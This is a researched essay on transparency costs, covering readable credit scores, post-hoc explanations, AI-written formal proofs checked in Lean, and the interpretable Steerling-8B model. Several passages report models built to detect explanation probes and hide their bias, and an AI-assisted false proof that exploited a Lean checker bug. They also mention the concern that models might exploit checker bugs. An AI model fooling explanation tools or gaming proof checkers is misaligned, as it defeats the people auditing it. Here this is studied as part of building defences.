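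A scorecard is safer from competition if every lender uses the same one, since none can then use a better score to take the best customers. SCHUFA is unusually close to this position because it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. A rival bureau would need similar records to offer a more accurate score. But lenders can combine SCHUFA's score with their own data, and those that do this well will regain an advantage in winning the best customers.

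### Attaching explanations to opaque models

A vendor can satisfy the duty to give reasons by attaching a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model. Many vendors use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that contributed to it. The method adds the factors to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

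Suppose an opaque model gives a typical applicant a 5% risk of default. High card debt alone would raise this to 8%, and a short credit history alone would raise it to 6%, but the two together raise it to 15%. Card debt adds 3 percentage points if counted first and 9 if counted second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 6. The short history adds 1 or 7 points, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the 10-point increase.

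But an applicant with both problems who reduced their card debt to a typical level would lower their risk by 9 percentage points, from 15% to 6%. The explanation attributes only 6 points to card debt, because the two factors interact. It lists the right factors in the right order, which may be enough for an American rejection notice, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should do. In a scorecard without interactions, removing a factor changes the total by exactly the points shown.

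Explanations can be deliberately misleading. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex but whose explanations hid this. Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP (a common way of estimating Shapley values), test a model on artificial cases that differ from real people. The models detected those cases and made unbiased predictions for them. This doesn't show that lenders do the same, but a regulator who saw only the explanations could miss it if they did.

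Tests on lending models have been more encouraging. The research group FinRegLab tested products from seven vendors, as well as free tools, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. They reported in 2022 that some tools reliably identified the factors behind rejections, but no tool worked best for every purpose. A careful lender can therefore give reasonably accurate reasons for an opaque model's decisions, but an applicant who receives two or three of those reasons in a letter cannot tell whether the lender was careful.

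Blattner, Spiess and Scott Nelson also studied whether regulators should allow opaque lending models. In their theoretical model, a regulator can learn only a limited amount about a lender's algorithm, and the lender does not fully share the regulator's aims. They find that requiring a fully readable algorithm is wasteful if complex ones predict much better and the two sides' aims do not differ too much. In that case, the regulator should allow complex algorithms but ask about the particular harm it fears, such as racial disparities. Standard explanations, which summarise a model's average behaviour, generally focus on the wrong things.

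They then applied this to American consumer lending data. Complex models, checked with explanations aimed at a specific problem, did better than simple transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards. This is strong evidence against requiring all models to be readable, as long as the regulator knows what to look for and has the power to look. Removing the effects test from Regulation B weakens that power, because it takes away a legal basis for checking the kind of disparity they had in mind. Their argument also concerns what a regulator needs, and a rejected applicant may want something different.

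### Whether the duty protects readable models

These laws require reasons, but none requires a readable model. Vendors can supply reasons for an opaque model, and the cost of doing so falls as explanation software improves, so the duty to explain does little to keep niche overlap low. Readable models keep some advantage where someone checks the reasons for accuracy, because producing accurate reasons from them costs almost nothing. The CFPB's circulars, since withdrawn, had made such checks more likely.

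SCHUFA's scorecard is the main evidence that pressure for explanations can still produce a readable model. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, rejected AI models because they would have made the score harder to explain. Work on the scorecard started in 2022, before the CJEU's first ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted it. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that commentators nevertheless think the rulings made greater transparency practically unavoidable. Political criticism of SCHUFA had also been growing for years.

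Lenders have been slow to adopt the new score. By March 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had bought the old industry scores were using it, and SCHUFA counted only eight of its 100 largest customers among them. It expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of the year. Banks usually have to notify their supervisor and get approval first, so the delay does not necessarily mean that they dislike the score. SCHUFA will stop offering the old scores after 2028, so lenders have less choice than they would in an ordinary market.

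SCHUFA's plan left out the models it builds for individual customers, and Huertas suggests that some lenders may need extra data or models of their own to make up for lost predictive power. A bank could then feed the readable score into an opaque model that makes the decision. The applicant could check the score but not the decision, although the bank would still owe them an explanation.

SCHUFA says people can calculate its new score themselves without any statistical knowledge, but the German consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people who could not work out why their rating had fallen and received only general answers when they asked. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. The federation selected striking cases from its advice centres between March and May 2026, so they do not show how common such problems are. According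 to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same risk class, 9% moved to a better one and 8% moved to a worse one.

Some of the complaints show the scorecard working as intended, because publishing the criteria let people argue about them. One person asked what their home had to do with their finances, and others objected to losing points for changing banks. But a readable score can still seem unreasonable to the people it describes, and publishing the criteria may bring a company more criticism than keeping them secret, which gives other bureaus a reason not to copy SCHUFA.

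### Wider access to credit

Lenders reply that a more accurate opaque model is also better for borrowers. Suppose a lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. It breaks even on loans with a default risk of 500/6,500, about 7.7%. It would refuse an applicant whose risk a scorecard estimates at 9%, but would approve the same applicant if a better model correctly estimated the risk at 5%.

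Some evidence comes from Upstart, an American company that arranges loans using machine learning and information such as education and employment. In results that the CFPB published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates averaging 16% lower. Upstart made the comparison itself, under an agreement that protected the company from some enforcement action. Its model also used both more data and a more flexible method, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

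The benefits may not reach the people who have the most trouble getting credit. Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning predictions for American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the newer methods. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores were less accurate for disadvantaged groups mainly because their credit records contained too little information, not because the models fitted the records badly. They estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approval rates.

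That weakens the lenders' case for opacity, since a scorecard can use new data too. Regular rent payments could add points, as a long-held credit card does. But such data often come from bank accounts, and the German law now bars scores from using information about payments into and out of them. One of vzbv's complainants, a 22-year-old, had lost points because his history of contracts and addresses was short. The remaining records contain little more about him that either a scorecard or an opaque model could use.

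## Verified software and proof checkers

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a proof gives much stronger assurance than a lender's reasons for refusing a loan, which can be wrong without the applicant finding out. Proofs about software used to cost so much that few buyers outside government and aviation paid for them. Since 2025, opaque AI models have written them at a fraction of the cost.

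### From specification to checked proof

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. For a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, the specification could be that the result equals n(n + 1)/2 for every n. The implementation is the program itself, which starts with a total of 0 and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n.

No amount of testing can cover every n, but a proof can. It shows that after k additions the total is always k(k + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when k and the total are both 0. If it is true after k additions, the next one brings the total to

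k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. It therefore still holds after n additions.

On a real computer the proof might fail. If the program stores the total in 32 bits, the largest total it can hold is 4,294,967,295, and the sum exceeds that when n reaches 92,682. Testing every n up to 1,000 would not reveal the problem. The engineer has to use more bits for the total or limit the specification to n up to 92,681.

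The last step is to run the proof through a checker, a program that applies the rules of logic line by line and rejects anything that doesn't follow. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a proof counts only if a small central component called the kernel accepts it. The rest of the software can be as complicated as its developers like, because a mistake there should only produce a proof that the kernel rejects. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running other checkers too, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug.

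Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The AI then proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and decompressing it returns the original.

### seL4 and Linux

An operating system's kernel divides memory and processor time among programs and controls how they communicate. In 2009, researchers in Sydney finished proving that the C code of the seL4 kernel does what its specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* reports that the proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C and took 20 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. Nearly half of the 20 person-years went into tools that later projects could reuse, and the researchers expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six.

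Later proofs covered security. Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of this work, announced in August that it had completed a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones. The proof shows that a program running on seL4 cannot learn information without authorisation. Like the other proofs, it assumes that the hardware works as described, so it would not rule out an attack like Spectre, disclosed in 2018, which extracts secrets from the timing of a processor's operations.

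Linux has about 40 million lines of code, thousands of times more than seL4, and runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. seL4 has users in defence, in research and at the Chinese carmaker NIO. It is fast, but file systems, networking and device drivers all have to run as separate programs on top of it.

That separation also makes it secure, because a faulty driver can't take over the whole machine, as it can in Linux. In 2018 Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser examined 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities and judged that 96% would not have been critical in a system built from a small kernel and separate programs. The figure may be too high, because Heiser led the development of seL4 and the comparison was with a hypothetical system.

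The best-known practical test came from HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. At the start, hired attackers easily took control of an ordinary quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt the software of several vehicles with verified parts, including an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird. They put seL4 on one of the helicopter's computers and ran Linux in a compartment on top. The attackers had six weeks and began with access to that compartment. They could crash it but could not reach the systems that flew the helicopter.

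Six weeks of failed attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, but the attacks tested things the proof leaves out, such as whether engineers connected the parts correctly. Little Bird also shows that engineers can keep Linux for its features and use seL4 to contain the damage when Linux fails.

### Who paid for proofs

Aircraft makers cannot sell an airliner until regulators approve its software, usually under a standard called DO-178C. Software whose failure could cause a crash has to meet 71 objectives. One requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 of these tests, and flight software contains thousands of decisions.

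DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets manufacturers use formal proofs in place of some tests. Airbus had already done this for parts of the A380's flight software. In an airliner, a proof can replace expensive required testing, whereas elsewhere it is an extra cost on top of a modest amount of testing. The standard does not require proofs, so a supplier that prefers testing can sell to the same customers.

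Seventeen years after the first proof of seL4, governments still pay for much of the work on it, and it depends partly on the protection from market competition that this money provides. Proofcraft's 2026 projects had support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, DARPA and Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency for cybersecurity research.

Verified software remained a small niche mainly because it was expensive to produce. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Newer tools automate more of the work, but programmers often have to guide them with logical annotations that most have never learned to write. Software companies also rarely have to compensate customers for bugs, so they have little reason to pay to prevent them.

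Verified software was also slow to gain features, because developers had to extend the proof whenever they changed the program. Carmakers want to run critical and less critical tasks on one processor, but the version of seL4 that supports this got its first correctness proof only in June 2026, and only for one family of processors. Linux has supported multiple processors since 1996, while Proofcraft is still extending seL4's proofs to computers with several processor cores, using a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

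Cryptography is well suited to formal verification because its programs are short, rarely change and follow exact published standards. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for its implementations of two new encryption and signature standards. According to the technology writer Luca Reinhardt, the library containing these implementations runs on 2.5 billion devices. Verified software can therefore be widespread as a small part of products that nobody has verified as a whole.

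### How AI changed the cost of proof

AI quickly got better at writing proofs. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could at first complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey, at the National University of Singapore, later used Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a programming language for blockchain contracts. The work took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey worked out the new strategies.

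By September 2026, AI could handle far larger proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) compares his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, with Anthropic's conversion of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

| Proof | Who wrote it | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof | People | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
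| Kepler conjecture | People | 500,000 | About 20 person-years |
| Move safety check | One researcher with Claude | 39,000 | 27 working days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI | 13 million | 11 days |

The line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs are often much longer than necessary. Elapsed time also leaves out the cost of computing. Even so, the drop from 20 years of expert labour to 11 days is very large.

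In October, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude on 123 existing open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on many generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted the project's tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the programs fail. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that formal verification is no longer impractical for most real projects.

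Google DeepMind followed in November with proofs about the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a team of AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs cover the machine code that the processor runs, so a mistake in translating the program into machine code could not invalidate them. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which describe the processor and state what Signal should guarantee. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read those in six and a half working weeks, while reading the proofs as well would take more than 30 years.

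These projects change how verified software competes with ordinary software, because a verified product with no performance gap does not need a separate group of buyers. Buyers of seL4 had to give up many of Linux's features to get a proof, whereas Signal's users get one for the software they already have. Claude has also proved that the zlib code inside Linux follows its published standard.

Cheaper proofs do not necessarily reduce the safety tax, however, because AI also makes unverified software cheaper to write. seL4 took about two years of work to write and 20 to prove. If AI cut both figures to a tenth, the proof would still take ten times as much work as the program, although its lower cost would be easier to justify when a failure would be as expensive as before.

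### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he released no paper, only a four-page note and the source code. The code was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than a year to read without a break at one line every two seconds.

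The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They began with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll had described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (March 2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.

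Several programs checked the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

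On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein also confirmed this version, using six checkers.

Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before they understood it. Rubinstein's guide, which AI models helped to write, had reached 265 pages by November 22 but still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Mathematicians can use the result immediately, but they have to wait for a readable account to learn why it is true.

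### Why opaque provers need simple checkers

Without a proof checker, errors in AI-written proofs can go unnoticed until after publication, as OpenAI's October manuscripts show. On October 6, the company posted 722 papers by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

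About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A checker rejects mistakes such as a wrong sign, but for the roughly 400 papers without code, a specialist has to read each argument and may easily miss one.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects a false proof and the model tries again. He expected AI to increase the demand for verification as well as reduce its cost, since people would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review the code themselves. The checker therefore complements the opaque prover.

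Developers have responded by building more checkers. Breitner counts 36 in a public collection, and Lean now includes four besides its original one. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved that it never accepts a false proof. Breitner's earlier design was too slow because it justified each step in a simpler logical system as it ran. Con-leche doesn't need to do this because its correctness proof covers every run in advance. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the original, unverified checker on the whole of Mathlib.

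Checkers can be useful without being profitable. Lean and its checkers are free, and a nonprofit, the Lean FRO, employs people to develop them. Checkers also do not protect human provers from AI competition, since the kind of work that took seL4's developers 20 years is now open to any AI model whose proofs pass the check.

Checking can also require more computing power than most outsiders have. When Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. The much shorter version of the Riemann proof suggests that AI can reduce this problem too.

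#### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and the proof hid an invalid expression there. An old version of nanoda, another checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

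Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura offered some counterevidence: a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to search for more bugs in Lean's checker, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all the bugs the search found. Because these bugs came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second checker catches mistakes in ordinary use.

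Some people worried that an AI model would find it easier to exploit a bug than to write a difficult proof. Breitner had not seen a model try this unless explicitly asked to. Con-leche makes such exploits much harder, but its guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the software used to compile and run it works. To guard against faults in that software, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same method. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

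### Wrong specifications

A correct proof of the wrong statement is harder to catch than a bug, because every checker will accept it. The zlib theorem guarantees that decompression recovers the original data, but a program that just copied its input would satisfy it too. Somebody has to notice that the theorem doesn't require the compressed files to be smaller.

Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. One paper solved an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary.

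Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. By September 2026, experts had already checked a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. By contrast, the company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, whose statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a badly run effort to formalise mathematics would probably do lasting damage.

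Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise the related objection that an AI converting a written proof into Lean may change the argument until the checker accepts it, so the check does not show that the written version is right. They found a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, but experts can still agree on what a particular theorem means. The objection matters to readers of the written proof, but anyone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof if it states the theorem correctly.

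Software specifications are usually harder to get right than mathematical ones, because no textbook defines what a program should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. Their company sells help with this, but Branwen's bottleneck argument supports them, since people would still have to do the slow work of specification even if proofs were free and instant. Anthropic and Theorem avoided the bottleneck by reusing existing tests, but as a result most of their proofs show only that a library won't crash, not that it gives the right answers.

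### Properties nobody can formalise

For many tasks people give to AI, nobody knows how to write a specification. To prove that its software always recognises pedestrians, a carmaker would first have to define a pedestrian in terms of the numbers from a camera. Researchers can prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture will not change a neural network's answer, but they cannot prove that the answer was right, because the only definition of the right answer is what a person would say.

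Engineers can sometimes prove something simpler about the system around the network. They might prove that a car never exceeds 30 km/h in a certain area, whatever the network outputs. This would contain the network much as seL4 contained Linux on Little Bird. ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded tools for writing specifications of more complicated physical systems. A limit on a car's speed is easy to state because speed is a number, but nobody has a comparable definition of honest advice or a fair summary, so buyers cannot yet use a proof checker to verify whether a chatbot provides either.

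## Language models built to be interpretable

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot's advice is honest, but some buyers might settle for seeing part of the reasoning behind it. Guide Labs, a start-up, builds language models that allow this, and in February 2026 it released the weights of one, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. For each word the model produces, users can see which named concepts made that word more or less likely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's June 2026 study, reports that the penalty for building a model this way does not grow with the model's size. If that holds at larger scales, interpretable models could stay a fixed distance behind opaque ones, which a niche product can survive more easily than a widening gap.

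### How Steerling-8B works

A language model turns its input text into a list of numbers called the hidden state. In Steerling-8B, this list has 4,096 numbers. To score each word in the vocabulary, a final layer multiplies the numbers by that word's weights and adds up the results. A higher score makes the word more likely. In an ordinary model, the numbers in the hidden state need not correspond to ideas that a person would recognise.

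Steerling-8B splits the hidden state h into three parts before the final layer:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of 33,732 known concepts, with names such as "Investing and Capital Markets" or "Second-Person Address". The term u is a weighted sum of about 101,000 concepts found during training, which have no names at first, and ε is the remainder.

The known concepts come from Atlas, a labelling system that Guide Labs ran over more than a trillion tokens of training text. Training penalises the model for missing the labelled concepts and for storing the same information in both k and u. Training also randomly removes the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

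Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, each concept makes a separate contribution to each word's score. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the contribution as

a(v · w),

where a is how active the concept is, from 0 to 1, v is the concept's own list of numbers, and w is the word's weights.

Suppose a model with two numbers in its hidden state has to complete "They walked to the bank to get a …". The weights are (1, 0) for "loan" and (0, 1) for "fish".

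| Part | Activity | Concept's numbers | Added to hidden state | Score for "loan" | Score for "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (known) | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Rivers (known) | 0.1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unnamed (discovered) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual | | | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | (2.4, 0.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |

"Loan" is about six times as likely as "fish" (e^(2.4 − 0.6) ≈ 6), mostly because of the finance concept. If a user sets that concept to zero and leaves the others unchanged, both words score 0.6 and become equally likely.

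### What users still cannot read

The contributions always add up exactly, but only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Anyone could split an opaque model's hidden state in the same way, using badly chosen concepts and a huge residual. The explanation is useful only if the residual is small and the concepts' names are accurate.

Guide Labs calculates that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to word scores in the finished model. This includes the discovered concepts, which people have to interpret after training, much as they do with the inside of an opaque model.

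The names of the known concepts are only roughly right. Guide Labs had another language model rate how well each name matched the words that the concept makes most likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. A concept can also carry information that its name leaves out. For example, one called "sports" might encode gender as well, in which case its contribution would be correct but its name would be misleading.

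In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) asked Clarity, the company's chatbot, to describe a computer scientist, and it described a man. When they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", it gave a gender-neutral description. They concluded that people could be more confident about using the chatbot in hiring. But someone looking for gender bias might not think to check a concept with that name, and neutral wording does not show that the model would judge men's and women's applications equally.

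One forum user, in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This is only partly right, because the final layer uses the concepts to calculate each score, but 32 opaque layers determine how active each concept is. In the example, a user can see that the finance concept raised the score for "loan" but not why the model treated the sentence as being about finance. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says its guarantee covers particular questions about an output, not every part of the model.

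The residual sacrifices some interpretability for performance. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no residual, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, accuracy was about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Guessing would score 25%, so leaving out the residual eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance. The company kept the residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the model may need it mainly during training.

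### The scaling study

Guide Labs compared four families of models. The first predicts the next word, as most chatbots do. The second is a diffusion model, which fills in masked words and can work on several at once. The other two add the concept module to these designs. For each family, the company trained models of four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable with each budget. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word, so lower is better.

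Guide Labs then fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b, where L is the lowest loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants. It also estimated a floor, the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used.

| Family | Exponent b | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Next-word with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

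*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the effect of the concept module as "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". In the detailed results, however, the offset is a change in the exponents, not a constant difference in loss, so the gap between models with concepts and ordinary models changes as compute increases. The models with concepts improve faster, so on these figures they would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

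Guide Labs does not claim that they would. It attributes the steeper curves to the smallest models, in which the concept module takes up as much as 89% of the parameters and leaves little room for anything else. Those models do unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look faster. The lower floors are also hard to take literally, because both models in each pair learned from the same text, some of which no model could predict. The curves are therefore good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty at these sizes, but they don't establish that the penalty is constant.

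Earlier experiments support the company's claim more directly. Ismail and colleagues trained three sizes of each design with and without the concept module. The loss curves were nearly parallel on logarithmic scales, meaning that the module raised the loss by a modest, nearly constant percentage.

#### How far the evidence reaches

The study describes its range as three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest listed budget, but Guide Labs did not train an opaque version for comparison. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 260 times as many as Steerling-8B.

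Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.61 predicted from the smaller models. The difference could come from a penalty that grew with scale or from mistakes in training. Guide Labs masked too many words late in the main training run, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Another 150 billion tokens of training with less masking and more mathematics and code raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

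Small trial runs had not revealed this problem, or that the known and discovered concepts would begin to overlap in the last third of training. Guide Labs' experiments could likewise fail to reveal a drawback that appears only at frontier scale.

The company also ran the study on its own product, though it published unfavorable details. An independent group could test the main claim by training a matched pair of 8-billion-parameter models, one with concepts and one without.

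#### Converting loss into compute

Guide Labs plots the losses of its paired models but does not say how much extra compute the interpretable ones need to match the others. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.06), where C is training compute, a model whose loss is r times as high needs r^(1/0.06) times the compute to reach the same loss.

Closing a 1% gap in loss therefore takes about 18% more compute, a 2% gap takes 39% more, and a 5% gap takes 2.3 times as much.

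The comparison leaves out some of what it took to make the model interpretable. Guide Labs chose a diffusion design partly because it makes explanations easier, but the study measures only the effect of adding concepts to a design already chosen. Labelling the training data also took computing power. Atlas's labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters, so running it over 1.5 trillion tokens would take roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 2–3% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Other models trained on the same text could reuse the labels.

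The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Guide Labs expects its share to fall below 1% in frontier models. That forecast assumes the list of known concepts stays the same length, but the company hopes to eventually have millions of concepts. In the current design, each known concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would add about 8.2 billion parameters and double the size of the model.

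### Readability in larger models

Guide Labs found that models built to its design became easier to interpret as compute increased. The models detected labelled concepts more accurately, separated known from discovered concepts more cleanly, and relied less on the residual, and their concepts matched their names better. By contrast, researchers often expect larger models to be harder to read because they pack more ideas into overlapping patterns.

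Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping them separate, while more data made the concepts match their human labels more closely. This suggests that a developer who wants accurate labels should spend more of its budget on data.

Guide Labs' predictions for Steerling-8B were close, but it slightly underestimated the residual. It expected concepts to account for 91.9% of the contributions, and the actual figure was 87.6%. These measures cover only the last step of the calculation, so they don't show whether the opaque layers before it become easier or harder to understand.

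### Seven benchmarks

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which it says were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives the average score on all seven tests, the score on GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems), and the average on the other six tests.

| Model | All seven | GSM8K | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
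| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average score is about 11% below the average of its six rivals and 23% below the best of them. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of its GSM8K score. Guide Labs had added mathematics to the training data after the model did poorly on that test, so the higher score probably reflects the data more than the design.

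The comparison doesn't show how much interpretability itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data, compute and age. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute than the other models, but its developers could use better-filtered data than was available in 2023. The result shows that an interpretable model built on a small budget can do about as well as ordinary models from a few years earlier.

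### Other designs

Guide Labs adapted its design from concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. Such a model might examine an X-ray, score it for named features such as bone spurs, and base its diagnosis only on those scores. Later researchers relaxed this restriction to recover accuracy, as Guide Labs did by adding the residual.

In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues introduced a language model called Backpack, which stores several "senses" for each word and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. People can inspect and edit the senses, but an opaque network computes the weights. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million, so it needed about 37% more parameters.

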